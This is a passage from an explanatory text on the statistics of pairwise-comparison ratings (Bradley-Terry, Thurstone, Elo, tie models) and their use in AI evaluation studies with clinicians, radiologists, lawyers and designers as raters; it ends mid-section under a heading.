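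To estimate the strengths, researchers look for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Let w_ij be the number of times item i beat item j. If the choices are independent, their joint probability, the likelihood, is the product of the individual win probabilities. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

log-likelihood = Σ w_ij ln( π_i / (π_i + π_j) )

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each strength is zero. That condition simplifies to

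total wins of i = Σ_j n_ij π_i / (π_i + π_j)

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for item i. The best-fitting strengths are thus the ones that reproduce every item's total number of wins exactly. The results for individual pairs may still be off.

This equation usually has no direct solution, because π_i appears on both sides. Zermelo's method starts from a guess and repeats an update:

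new π_i = total wins of i / Σ_j ( n_ij / (π_i + π_j) )

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 trials, and B beats C in 70 of 100. Keep B's strength at 1 and start A at 1 as well. The first update moves A to 70/(100/2), or 1.4. The next two give 1.68 and 1.88, and the values creep towards 2.33, which is 7/3. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into a faster update:

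new π_i = Σ_j ( w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j) ) / Σ_j ( w_ji / (π_i + π_j) )

In the example, A moves to 35/15, or 2.33, in a single step. In Newman's simulated tournaments of 1,000 players, Zermelo's method needed an average of 1,270 iterations and the new method needed 12. On a real set of 247,531 judgements about which of two photographed people looked older, Zermelo's method needed 911 iterations and the new method needed 22. Both methods give the same answer, and any method is fast enough for a small study.

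Many researchers use ordinary logistic regression software instead. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, uses the usual setup. Each comparison is one row, with +1 in the column for the model shown as A and −1 in the column for the model shown as B. The outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The fitted coefficients are the Bradley-Terry scale values.

### Predicting an unseen pair

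In the example, nobody has compared A with C. Both models predict the result of that comparison by adding the distance from A to B to the distance from B to C.

| | A to B | B to C | A to C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone Case V | 0.74σ | 0.74σ | 1.48σ | 85.3% |
| Bradley-Terry (log-odds) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 84.5% |

In Case V, a 70% preference rate corresponds to a gap of 0.524 standard deviations. Doubling the gap gives 1.049, which corresponds to a preference rate of 85.3% under the normal curve. In Bradley-Terry, adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so doubling the gap squares the odds of 7 to 3. This gives 49 to 9, or 84.5%.

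The predictions differ by 0.8 percentage points. Even if the two 70% figures were exact, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 comparisons of A with C for this gap to reach two standard errors, far more than any expert panel provides. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives easier computation as one reason for preferring Bradley-Terry. The relative difference between the models' predictions is larger at the extremes. If A beats B and B beats C in 95% of trials each, Bradley-Terry predicts that C will beat A about 28 times in 10,000, and Case V predicts about 5.

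The choice of curve therefore matters much less than the assumption both curves share, that distances add up. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this assumption to calculate the expected win rate for one pair among three items from the win rates for the other two pairs. If the observed rate is far from the expected one, or the three items form a cycle, a single scale does not describe the choices.

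### What the scale does not have

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so researchers may set either one item's value or the average value to zero. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

Researchers can combine scores from two studies only if at least one item appears in both. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, deals with this by comparing every new system with the same 20 systems. The judgements among those 20 never change, and each new system gets a separate fit, so adding another does not change existing scores.

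A shared item fixes the scale's zero but not its unit, which in both models is set by the raters' inconsistency. Suppose two groups of raters both see an average difference of one point between two images. If the first group's impressions of each image vary with a standard deviation of 1, its raters will choose the better image 76% of the time. If the second group is more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its raters will choose that image 92% of the time. Scaling the groups separately will place the images twice as far apart for the second group, even though the average difference is the same. A wider spread of scores from experts than from a crowd may therefore mean only that the experts are more consistent.

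### Ties

Neither basic model allows a tie. The simplest remedy, which Chatbot Arena has used, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry give ties their own probability.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, supposes that raters call a tie whenever the difference between their impressions is smaller than some threshold. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, give its win probability, here with θ for the tie parameter:

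P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

θ is 1 if raters never tie and grows with the threshold. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after A's wins and B's wins. In the Davidson model, from 1970, the tie has a weight of its own, which depends on both strengths:

P(tie) = 2ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + 2ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(A wins) has the same denominator, with π_A as its numerator. Newman notes that ν is the odds of a tie between two equal items. In both models, ties become rarer as the items get further apart on the scale.

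How a study handles ties affects the distances between scale values. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20, and raters call 30 ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both A and B, the score is 65 to 35, and the strength of A relative to B is 1.86. In the Rao-Kupper model it is 2. In the Davidson model it is 2.5, the ratio of wins to losses. A researcher who compares scores from two studies should check that both handled ties the same way.

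With fewer ties, the differences are small. Cattelan uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared all 15 pairs of six European universities, choosing where they would rather spend a term abroad or stating no preference. When a Thurstone model counted each tie as half a win for each university, London scored 0.98 above Stockholm, the least popular. The normal-curve counterpart of the Rao-Kupper model for ties put the gap at 1.00 and gave the same ranking.

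The tie model does less well at predicting the ties themselves. Students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona in 22% of cases, but Cattelan's estimates imply only 12%. The model uses the same threshold for every pair, so it can't account for whatever makes people indifferent between those two cities in particular. Ameli and colleagues found the same problem in Chatbot Arena votes, where models with a single tie parameter had errors of more than 10% on ties. They let the parameter vary from pair to pair and cut the errors by a factor of about a hundred.

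### Perfect records and missing links

If an item wins every comparison, its score has no finite estimate, because a higher score always makes the observed wins more probable. A perfect record is quite likely in an expert study with ten comparisons per item, whereas in a large crowd someone will usually choose the weaker item at least once.

The same failure can affect a whole group of items. Newman states that a solution requires a chain of wins from every item to every other. If all the real photographs beat all the generated ones, no chain leads from a generated image to a real one, and the distance between the two groups has no finite estimate. If a researcher compares A only with B, and C only with D, nothing links the two pairs. Newman had to drop 3 of the 66 animals from his data on fights among vervet monkeys to meet the condition.

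One remedy, used by Newman, is to give each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an opponent of average strength. An item with ten wins out of ten against average opponents then has 11 wins and 1 loss, and its score is ln 11, or 2.40. With 30 wins out of 30, the score is 3.43. These scores are finite, but they depend partly on the choice of fictitious results, especially when there are few real comparisons. Another remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood and so pulls all scores towards zero.

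### Elo ratings

AI leaderboards often report scores as Elo ratings, after the system that chess organisations use. The Elo formula for A's chance of beating B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. In the 70-70 example, A is 147 points above B and 294 above C. A lead of 4 points, like the one between the two Gemini models in November 2026, means winning 50.6% of decisive votes.

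What differs is the way of estimating the ratings. A chess player's rating changes after each game:

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. Recent games count for more, which suits players who improve or decline. An AI model with fixed weights does neither, yet the order of its matches still affects its rating. Suppose A and B both start at 1400 with K at 32, and each wins one of two games. If A wins the first, A ends at 1398.5 and B at 1401.5. If B wins the first, the ratings are reversed.

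Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the match order. When the true win rate was close to 50%, a single order often gave an unstable ranking, especially with a large K. They recommend averaging over at least 100 random orders. Match order does not affect a Bradley-Terry fit to all matches at once, because the fit uses only the win totals and the number of comparisons for each pair. *What Wins a Vote?* uses this kind of fit and takes only the 400-point unit from Elo, with the average model set at 1000.

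### Checking the fit

Researchers can check any fitted scale by comparing predicted and observed win rates, as Thurstone did with his scale of crimes. The Vienna survey has 15 observed rates and only five free scale values, so the model could easily have fitted poorly. The table compares predictions from Cattelan's half-win estimates with the students' choices, again counting ties as half-wins.

| | Predicted | Observed |
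|---|---|---|
| London over Stockholm | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| London over Paris | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| Paris over Milan | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Milan over St. Gallen | 46.6% | 49.2% |
| St. Gallen over Stockholm | 62.7% | 59.4% |

The last row is the largest miss among all 15 pairs. Dividing it by the standard error shows whether chance could explain it. With 303 independent answers, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so chance could explain a miss of 3.3 points. With 20 answers per pair, as in many expert studies, the standard error would be about 10 points, and this check might not detect even a badly wrong model.

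The check also requires more pairs than are needed to estimate the scale values. In the 70-70 example, both models fit perfectly because there are two observed rates and two distances to estimate. Only a direct comparison of A with C could reveal a poor fit.

A single scale can fit the data well even when the raters do not share it. Cattelan also fitted a model that accounts for the students' languages. In that model, a good knowledge of Italian raised Milan's score by 1.00, equal to the distance between London and Stockholm on the common scale. The common scale still predicted every pair to within 3.3 points because it describes the average of this mixture of students, so a different share of Italian speakers would have changed Milan's score.

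### A contouring study with two sets of win rates

Predicted and observed win rates differ widely in a study of brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere. Before radiotherapy, a physician draws a contour around each tumour on the scan. *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested TUM-SAM, an AI system that draws these contours automatically.

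Three physicians and the AI contoured the tumours of the same 20 patients. The physicians then compared the contours in pairs, tumour by tumour, without knowing who had drawn them. They never judged their own contours and could not call a tie. Han and colleagues report both the raw win rates and the probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model.

| AI against | Raw win rate | Model win probability |
|---|---|---|
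| Physician A | 86.8% | 55.6% |
| Physician B | 81.2% | 56.0% |
| Physician C | 85.7% | 54.5% |

The preference for the AI is clear in the raw rates but slight in the model probabilities. In log-odds, the model shrinks the AI's lead by a factor of six to ten. Han and colleagues say this difference is expected because the model forces all four sets of contours into one consistent ranking and adjusts for the habits of each rater and the difficulty of each patient.

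The first reason cannot explain the gap. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each competitor's total wins. The AI met each physician equally often by design, so its three fitted win probabilities would have to average 84.6%, the average of its raw rates. A consistent ranking could raise one and lower another, but it could not bring all three down to about 55%.

The adjustments should not have this effect either. A strict rater or a difficult scan affects both contours in a pair, and anything that affects both equally cancels out of the difference. Cattelan notes more generally that a rater's characteristics can enter these models only if they favour some items over others.

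Two details of the method are more likely causes. One is the ridge penalty, which Han and colleagues added because some pairs had near-perfect win records, and whose strength they do not report. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared scores, the fitted model predicts fewer wins for the AI than it actually had, and the shortfall equals λ times the AI's score. The shortfall is about 29 wins per 100 comparisons involving the AI, and the published probabilities imply a score of 0.16, so λ would have to be about 180 per 100 comparisons if the penalty alone were responsible. With a λ of 1 and 100 comparisons, the AI's average win probability would fall only from 84.6% to about 83%.

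The coding of the data may also have contributed. Han and colleagues gave +1 to the contour that won and −1 to the one that lost, and added separate terms for each rater and patient. The signs are usually assigned by a rule that does not depend on which contour won, such as its side of the screen. If every row is coded from the winner's side, every row records a win, and the rater and patient terms can explain all the wins by themselves, leaving little for the contour scores to explain. Adding a second copy of each row, coded from the loser's side, would prevent this, but Han and colleagues do not report doing so.

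The paper's explanation is therefore inadequate, and the published details do not show which of these causes was responsible. The raw rates are the better guide to what the three physicians preferred. Han and colleagues calculated the model's confidence intervals by refitting the same model to resampled patients, so any distortion in the model would recur in every refit. The narrowness of those intervals, such as 53.5% to 57.3% against Physician A, is therefore no reason to trust the model's lower figures.

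Looking at individual cases, Han and colleagues found that the physicians' contours sometimes won when a tumour had a dark core of dead tissue, fluid or blood. On some of these tumours the AI outlined only the bright rim. Even a correct fit would have hidden this pattern, because a single score for the AI averages such failures with its successes on ordinary tumours.

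## What experts see that crowds miss, and what sways both

A physician will notice that a contour following only the bright rim of a tumour leaves out the core, but the same contour may look neat to someone who has never planned radiotherapy. Researchers pay for experts because they expect such knowledge to change which outputs raters choose.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Chatbot Arena in which only clinicians take part, asking their own medical questions. One user rejected a description of a microscope image because it mentioned a balloon-shaped structure that was not there. The other answer correctly identified a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease. A voter with no training in pathology could only have judged how convincing the two answers sounded.

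Like other raters, experts may favour a longer answer or one with more bold type. In a study that recruits only experts, it is hard to separate the effects of these habits on their judgements from the effects of their knowledge.

### Crowds and experts on the same outputs

The most direct way to test expertise is to have both groups judge the same outputs. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) did this for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Crowd workers had already scored the leading entries in a 2020 translation contest, and the researchers asked professional translators to mark the errors in those translations with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order from the crowd and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures matched the professionals' judgements better than the crowd's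 scores did. But the two groups followed different procedures, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports a similar gap for short stories. English teachers rated human-written stories above a language model's, but crowd workers did not, even after strict screening. The workers' ratings improved when they saw a model's story next to a human one, so the side-by-side format partly made up for their lack of expertise.

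In both studies the experts had professional training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) instead studied experience with using language models in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. Their annotators labelled each of 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training in detection. They recognised words that the models overuse and also noticed formality and a lack of originality.

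Realism judgements may depend more on knowing how generators write than on knowing an article's subject. This is a reason to doubt that radiologists will spot a synthetic scan just because they are good at reading real ones.

### Radiologists and synthetic chest X-rays

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, started from 320 real chest X-rays, 80 for each of four conditions. They turned the findings in each patient's report into a prompt for two general-purpose image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. For each prompt, each generator made one image from the text alone and another from the text plus a normal X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age, giving 1,280 synthetic images in total. Four radiologists viewed these and the 320 real X-rays one at a time in random order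 and called each real or synthetic. They knew the patient's age, sex, condition and main finding.

The radiologists caught 45.0% of the synthetic images. They caught 56.1% of the images made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray. A generator that edits a real X-ray can keep its ribs, grain and shading and has to invent only the disease. Radiologists caught pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, most often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generators render the fine line at the edge of the lung poorly.

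The radiologists caught only 45% of the synthetic images, but they wrongly flagged only 7.6% of the real ones. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier for faces and voices, these two rates give a d′ of about 1.3. Readers with that ability would pick the real image in about 82% of pairs. The radiologists called an image synthetic only when they were fairly sure, which lowered their accuracy because four fifths of the images were synthetic, a proportion they had not been told. They were right in only 54.5% of all judgements, while someone who called every image synthetic would have scored 80%.

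In a second round, Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the synthetic images that radiologist had missed, each beside the real X-ray of the patient whose report had supplied the prompt. They included only images that the generator had made from a real X-ray. This time the radiologists identified 79.1% of the OpenAI generator's images and 84.4% of the Google generator's. The table combines the two generators.

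| Radiologist | Experience | Caught when shown alone | Caught in a pair, of those missed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 43% | 98% |
| 2 | 16 years | 30% | 92% |
| 3 | 13 years | 51% | 71% |
| 4 | 4 years | 12% | 69% |

Some of the improvement is automatic. The second round contained only images that each reader had missed, so guessing would have caught half of them, and the readers had seen both images before. Still, 98% and 92% are far above chance. The second radiologist caught fewer images than the third when they appeared alone but did much better in pairs. The third radiologist's misses may have been harder images, but over both rounds the second still found 94% of these synthetic images and the third 85%. The second radiologist could evidently see differences that had not been enough to justify calling a single image synthetic.

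Success in pairs rises with years of experience in this table, but four people are too few to show that experience is the reason. Wang and colleagues also included no readers without medical training, so their study can't show how much of the radiologists' ability came from being radiologists.

### Two neuroradiologists at chance

Experts can also fail completely. Surgeons removing pituitary tumours want to know beforehand whether the tumour is soft enough to suck out or so fibrous that they will have to cut it. Diffusion-weighted MRI helps but takes extra scanning time. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to produce three types of diffusion image from an ordinary scan.

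Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of MRI experience, each judged 150 single images, half real and half synthetic. They were right 48.7% and 52.0% of the time. Like the chest radiologists, they called most images real. The first called 17.3% of the synthetic images and 20.0% of the real ones synthetic, and the second called 20.0% and 16.0% synthetic.

The false alarms separate this result from the chest study's. The chest radiologists flagged synthetic images about six times as often as real ones, while the neuroradiologists flagged both about equally often, so flagging more images would not have helped them. With 75 images of each kind per reader, the neuroradiology study could have missed a slight ability to tell them apart, but not one as strong as the chest radiologists had.

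The same two readers also rated image quality from 1 to 4. Real images averaged 3.12 and synthetic ones 2.96, which suggests a small visible difference, though the gap fell just short of statistical significance. The readers did not see real and synthetic images side by side, a format that had helped both the story raters and the chest radiologists.

Neither result shows whether the images are medically accurate. Wu and colleagues tested that separately by using the synthetic images to predict which tumours were fibrous. In 51 patients held out from training, the area under the ROC curve was 0.84 for the three synthetic image types combined and 0.61 for the ordinary scans. A program made those predictions from measured features of the tumours, not from how real the images looked, so an image that fooled both readers could still have misled the surgeon.

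### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

In legal work, the usual question is which output is better, and there is seldom an answer key. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore created the quality differences themselves. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview or revising an indemnification clause, from a private collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, they told the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, a good or an intermediate level. The level applied to depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, decisiveness and nuance all at once. They generated 50 versions at each level so that lawyers seldom judged identical texts.

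Yang and colleagues meant the differences to be subtle, and a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought them realistic for the work of junior colleagues. An AI judge preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good version to the intermediate one in 67. Other ways of creating the differences produced up to 90% agreement, but the researchers rejected them as too easy.

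The 51 practising lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. They alternated from task to task between comparing the three versions in pairs and scoring each version against a rubric. The rubric was a list of points that legal experts had written for that task, with deductions for errors. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
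| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The second row counts a tie between two rubric scores as half right. On that measure, comparisons lead by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The first row describes the same judgements, but there comparisons appear to succeed almost perfectly while rubrics almost fail.

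### How three levels stretch a correlation

The rank correlation here is Spearman's, which compares two orders and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. With three levels and no ties, it can take only four values for any one task: 1 for the right order, 0.5 for a swap of two neighbouring levels, −0.5, and −1. Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgements, computed the correlation for each task, and then averaged over the 30 tasks.

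Most of the difference comes from pooling the judgements. About 17 lawyers compared the versions for each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, that falls to about 64%. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 points between single judgements to 29 points between majorities.

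Using correlation then widens the gap again. Guessing gets 50% of majorities right and gives an average correlation of 0, while a perfect record gives a correlation of 1, so each percentage point above 50% adds 0.02 to the correlation. As a rough calculation, majorities that are right 93% and 64% of the time lead to average correlations of 0.86 and 0.28. The observed figures are a little further apart, partly because rubric scores do not behave like votes. With more lawyers, average rubric scores converge on the order the rubric produces, which for some tasks may not be the intended one.

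The number of judgements can matter more than their accuracy. The three lawyers with at most three years' experience were right in 74.6% of comparisons, more often than the whole group, but their rank correlation was only 0.571 because they had completed few tasks and there were few judgements to pool. Yang and colleagues warn that the high correlation in their main result does not mean that individual lawyers recover the order well. The 0.908 correlation is for a panel of about 17 lawyers, and a client who asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect the right choice closer to two times in three.

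The weakness may also be specific to these rubrics. Lawyers gave two versions the same score on about three quarters of the criteria, because both versions met the criterion or both missed it. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, most criteria concerned the six qualities, but mainly completeness. A rubric written to catch differences in nuance or decisiveness might have done better.

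### What length contributed

The excellent versions were also longer, and half of them were at least roughly twice as long as the matching intermediate ones. The higher-level text was longer in 99.3% of all pairs, so choosing the longer text every time would have matched the intended order far better than any of the lawyers did. Agreement with the intended order therefore cannot show whether a lawyer recognised better legal reasoning or just preferred the longer document.

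To find out, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent version and had the model rewrite the lower-level one to be longer than the excellent version by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent version had 1,500 words and the good one 1,000, the new good version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. The excellent version won 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% before the change.

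A simple model divides the original advantage in two. Let L be the part linked to length and Q the part linked to everything else, both in percentage points above 50%. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two lines gives L = 13.3, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points. The estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

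This 66% of the preference is not necessarily a mistake, since a longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and a careful lawyer should reward that. The rewriting may also have changed the lower-level text in other ways. But one result fits a crude preference for length. If extra words were valuable because of their content, a thousand more should have helped more than a hundred, yet in the original comparisons lawyers chose the higher-level text almost as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%).

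With lengths balanced, the model implies that the excellent versions would win 57.0% of comparisons. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics in the main study, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with lengths reversed. Comparisons may still detect quality better than rubrics do, but the original 12.7-point lead is weak evidence for that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for longer text could also explain part of the time saved, because choosing the longer text is quick.

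The length problem also complicates the results by experience. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice favoured the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may equally have been less impressed by long documents, in which case their lower score would reflect better judgement. There were only seven of them, and the length test results were not reported separately for them.

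The same doubt applies to AI judges. When Yang and colleagues gave the comparisons to Claude Opus 4.8, it chose the higher level 89.0% of the time, well above the lawyers' 66.9%. This may be because it is good at recognising careful legal analysis. But it is also a later version of the model that wrote the texts, so both may apply a similar standard of "excellent".

### Adjusting a ranking for style

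Most researchers cannot rewrite their outputs to test each feature, so they adjust for style statistically. They add terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A's answer wins = (s_A − s_B) + w(x_A − x_B)

Here x is a feature of the particular answer, such as its length, and w is the advantage that raters give it. Each feature has its own term. The method works because one model's answers vary in these features. If a model wins more often with its long answers than with its short ones, against the same rivals, the fit assigns the difference to w rather than to the model's scale value s. The method could not have separated length from quality in the original lawyers' comparisons, because the higher level was almost always the longer text.

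In MedArena, Wu and colleagues applied this method to 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, some of whom voted far more often than others. They adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96. Bold text made an answer more likely to be preferred, while lists made it less likely. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the rejected ones, but length had no significant effect once the fit accounted for the models and their formatting.

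Ratings can change considerably even with the correlation of 0.96. In the full table, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falls from 1139 to 1093 after the adjustment, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from 882 to 932. The gap between them shrinks from 257 points to 161, which lowers Gemini's expected win rate against Claude from 81% to 72% on the usual 400-point scale. The correlation measures whether the models keep their relative positions, so it would still be 1 if every gap shrank by half. The ratings have margins of error of around 50 points either way, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

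The order at the top also changed, but the paper describes the change differently in its text and its table. In the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from second place to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falls from first to third. In the table, which leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o overtakes Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In both accounts, the adjustment changed the winner but kept the broad order, which is what Wu and colleagues mean when they call the rankings stable.

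The adjustment may remove some information worth keeping. Clinicians explained 153 of their choices, and about a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, compared with about a fifth for accuracy. One doctor praised an answer because it "breaks out the information more clearly". Clear formatting is useful to someone reading between patients. Whether to subtract its effect depends on whether the study is meant to measure medical knowledge or helpfulness.

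MedArena's clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair, and a tenth of them took more than five and a half minutes. Wu and colleagues say a typical voter on the public site takes a few seconds. No crowd has judged the same medical answers, so nobody knows how much the clinicians' extra care and training changed the ranking.

### Law professors and answers of similar length

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) limited the effect of length before anyone voted. Sixteen American professors of contract law wrote questions that students might ask after class. The team selected 40 and gave each professor ten to answer, all written by colleagues. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the course textbook. The team told both systems to write 50 to 108 words per answer, which was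 the length of the middle half of the professors' sample answers. The professors then compared answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 choices, with no ties allowed.

The AI answers won 75.3% of their comparisons with professors' answers. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%. The professors had been told to spend about three minutes writing each answer and not to look anything up, so the result compares the systems with the quick replies a professor might give in office hours rather than with professors' best work.

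Even within this narrow range, length was the strongest of the seven text features that Salinas and colleagues used to predict the choices. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read by a standard formula did slightly worse, as did those with more questions and other prompts to guide the student.

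They then used the same seven features to predict how often the AI answers should have won, and the AI answers won more often than predicted. The regression had no term for who wrote an answer, so the effect of anything else that made the AI answers better could be attributed to features more common in them. That would raise the predicted win rate, so the remaining gap is stronger evidence than it may seem. But the features covered only things that a program can count, and this analysis could not distinguish substance from a fluent or confident manner that those features missed.

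The professors' warnings are more direct evidence about content. They could flag any answer they thought would harm a student's learning, and on average they flagged 12.1% of the answers written by professors and 3.5% of the AI ones. Professors may be slower to find fault with an answer they already prefer, but length alone seems unlikely to make a correct statement of the law look harmful.

Salinas and colleagues also found no clear relationship, among the sixteen professors, between how often a professor's own answers won and how well that professor recognised a colleague's strong answer, though they had expected there might be one. A language model, Llama-4 Maverick, then judged the same pairs and agreed with the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did. A cheap AI judge may therefore be able to extend a panel's ranking to new systems, and Salinas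 and colleagues went on to use one this way. But if the panel's majority unduly favours longer answers, a judge chosen for agreeing with it may well do the same.

### When the judges are models and the answers are known

The law and medicine studies cannot show whether the preferred answers were correct. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared preferences with answer keys, but all their judges were language models. Most of the results come from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Remeli and Hardt also used its larger version gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's o3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's gemma-3-27b-it.

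Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. The judge saw two answers to a question, without the key, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to between 5,000 and 115,000 of these choices per benchmark, and compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with their ranking by accuracy.

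On four of the benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. These correlations are harder to achieve than the lawyers' 0.908 because they cover at least ten models rather than three levels. However, Remeli and Hardt made the task somewhat easier by keeping only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point.

The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, tests knowledge of obscure facts. On this benchmark, comparisons put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, versus 38.2% when the same judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect on its own. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge cannot grade an answer reliably, but it may still pick out which of two answers looks more like the output of a model that has that knowledge.

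In nearly 60% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness could not decide the winner. The more accurate model still tended to win these. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to the judges' preference for answers that continued past the final result and restated it, which does not make an answer more correct. The ranking holds because a superficial habit reverses two models only if it favours the weaker one and its effect is larger than the real difference between them. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings little.

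The gaps between scores are less reliable than the ranking, as in MedArena, and Remeli and Hardt accept that style can distort the gaps. They had thousands of comparisons to average over, more than most expert panels can supply. A developer who knew what the judges liked could also train a model to repeat its answers, and the conference summary of *Correct Looks Better* says more work is needed to make sure such systems can't be easily tricked.

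## How far experts disagree with one another

Length and formatting can bias a whole panel in the same direction. Experts may also differ systematically from one another, which a single set of scale values cannot represent. Low agreement alone does not show that they do, because raters who share a scale also disagree often when two items are close.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, gave 20 professional designers the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, so differences between designers cannot come from their having seen different screens. The language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the screens as code from 100 short descriptions. Each description had four designs, which make six pairs. The designers saw two screens side by side and marked one as better or much better, with no option for a tie.

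On average, two designers picked the same screen in 62.4% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.248, which adds no new information because the choices split almost evenly between the two sides, so chance agreement is 50% and alpha is very close to 2 × 0.624 − 1. Agreement would have been 60.5% if the panel had split 15 to 5 on every pair and 66.3% if it had split 16 to 4, so the designers disagreed about as much as a panel in which nearly a quarter of the members dissent on every pair.

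The splits varied from pair to pair. Peng and colleagues report that 28.5% of comparisons had a disagreement rate of 96% or more, which is impossible as worded, because even when 20 designers split 10 to 10, only 100 of the 190 possible pairings of designers disagree (52.6%). The 96% makes sense as a share of that maximum, since a 12 to 8 split produces 96 disagreeing pairings. If so, 28.5% is probably the share of comparisons that split 12 to 8 or closer.

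Agreement also depended on the type of screen. It was 72% for forms but 54% to 57% for login pages, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms. The types with more agreement also drew more "much better" verdicts, with a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types. This pattern would arise if the designers shared a scale of quality, because they would agree more often and give stronger verdicts when the gap in quality was wider. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from pairs of similar quality. Working quickly may also have added to the disagreement, since the designers spent about 90 minutes on the 600 pairs, or nine seconds on each.

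### What divided them

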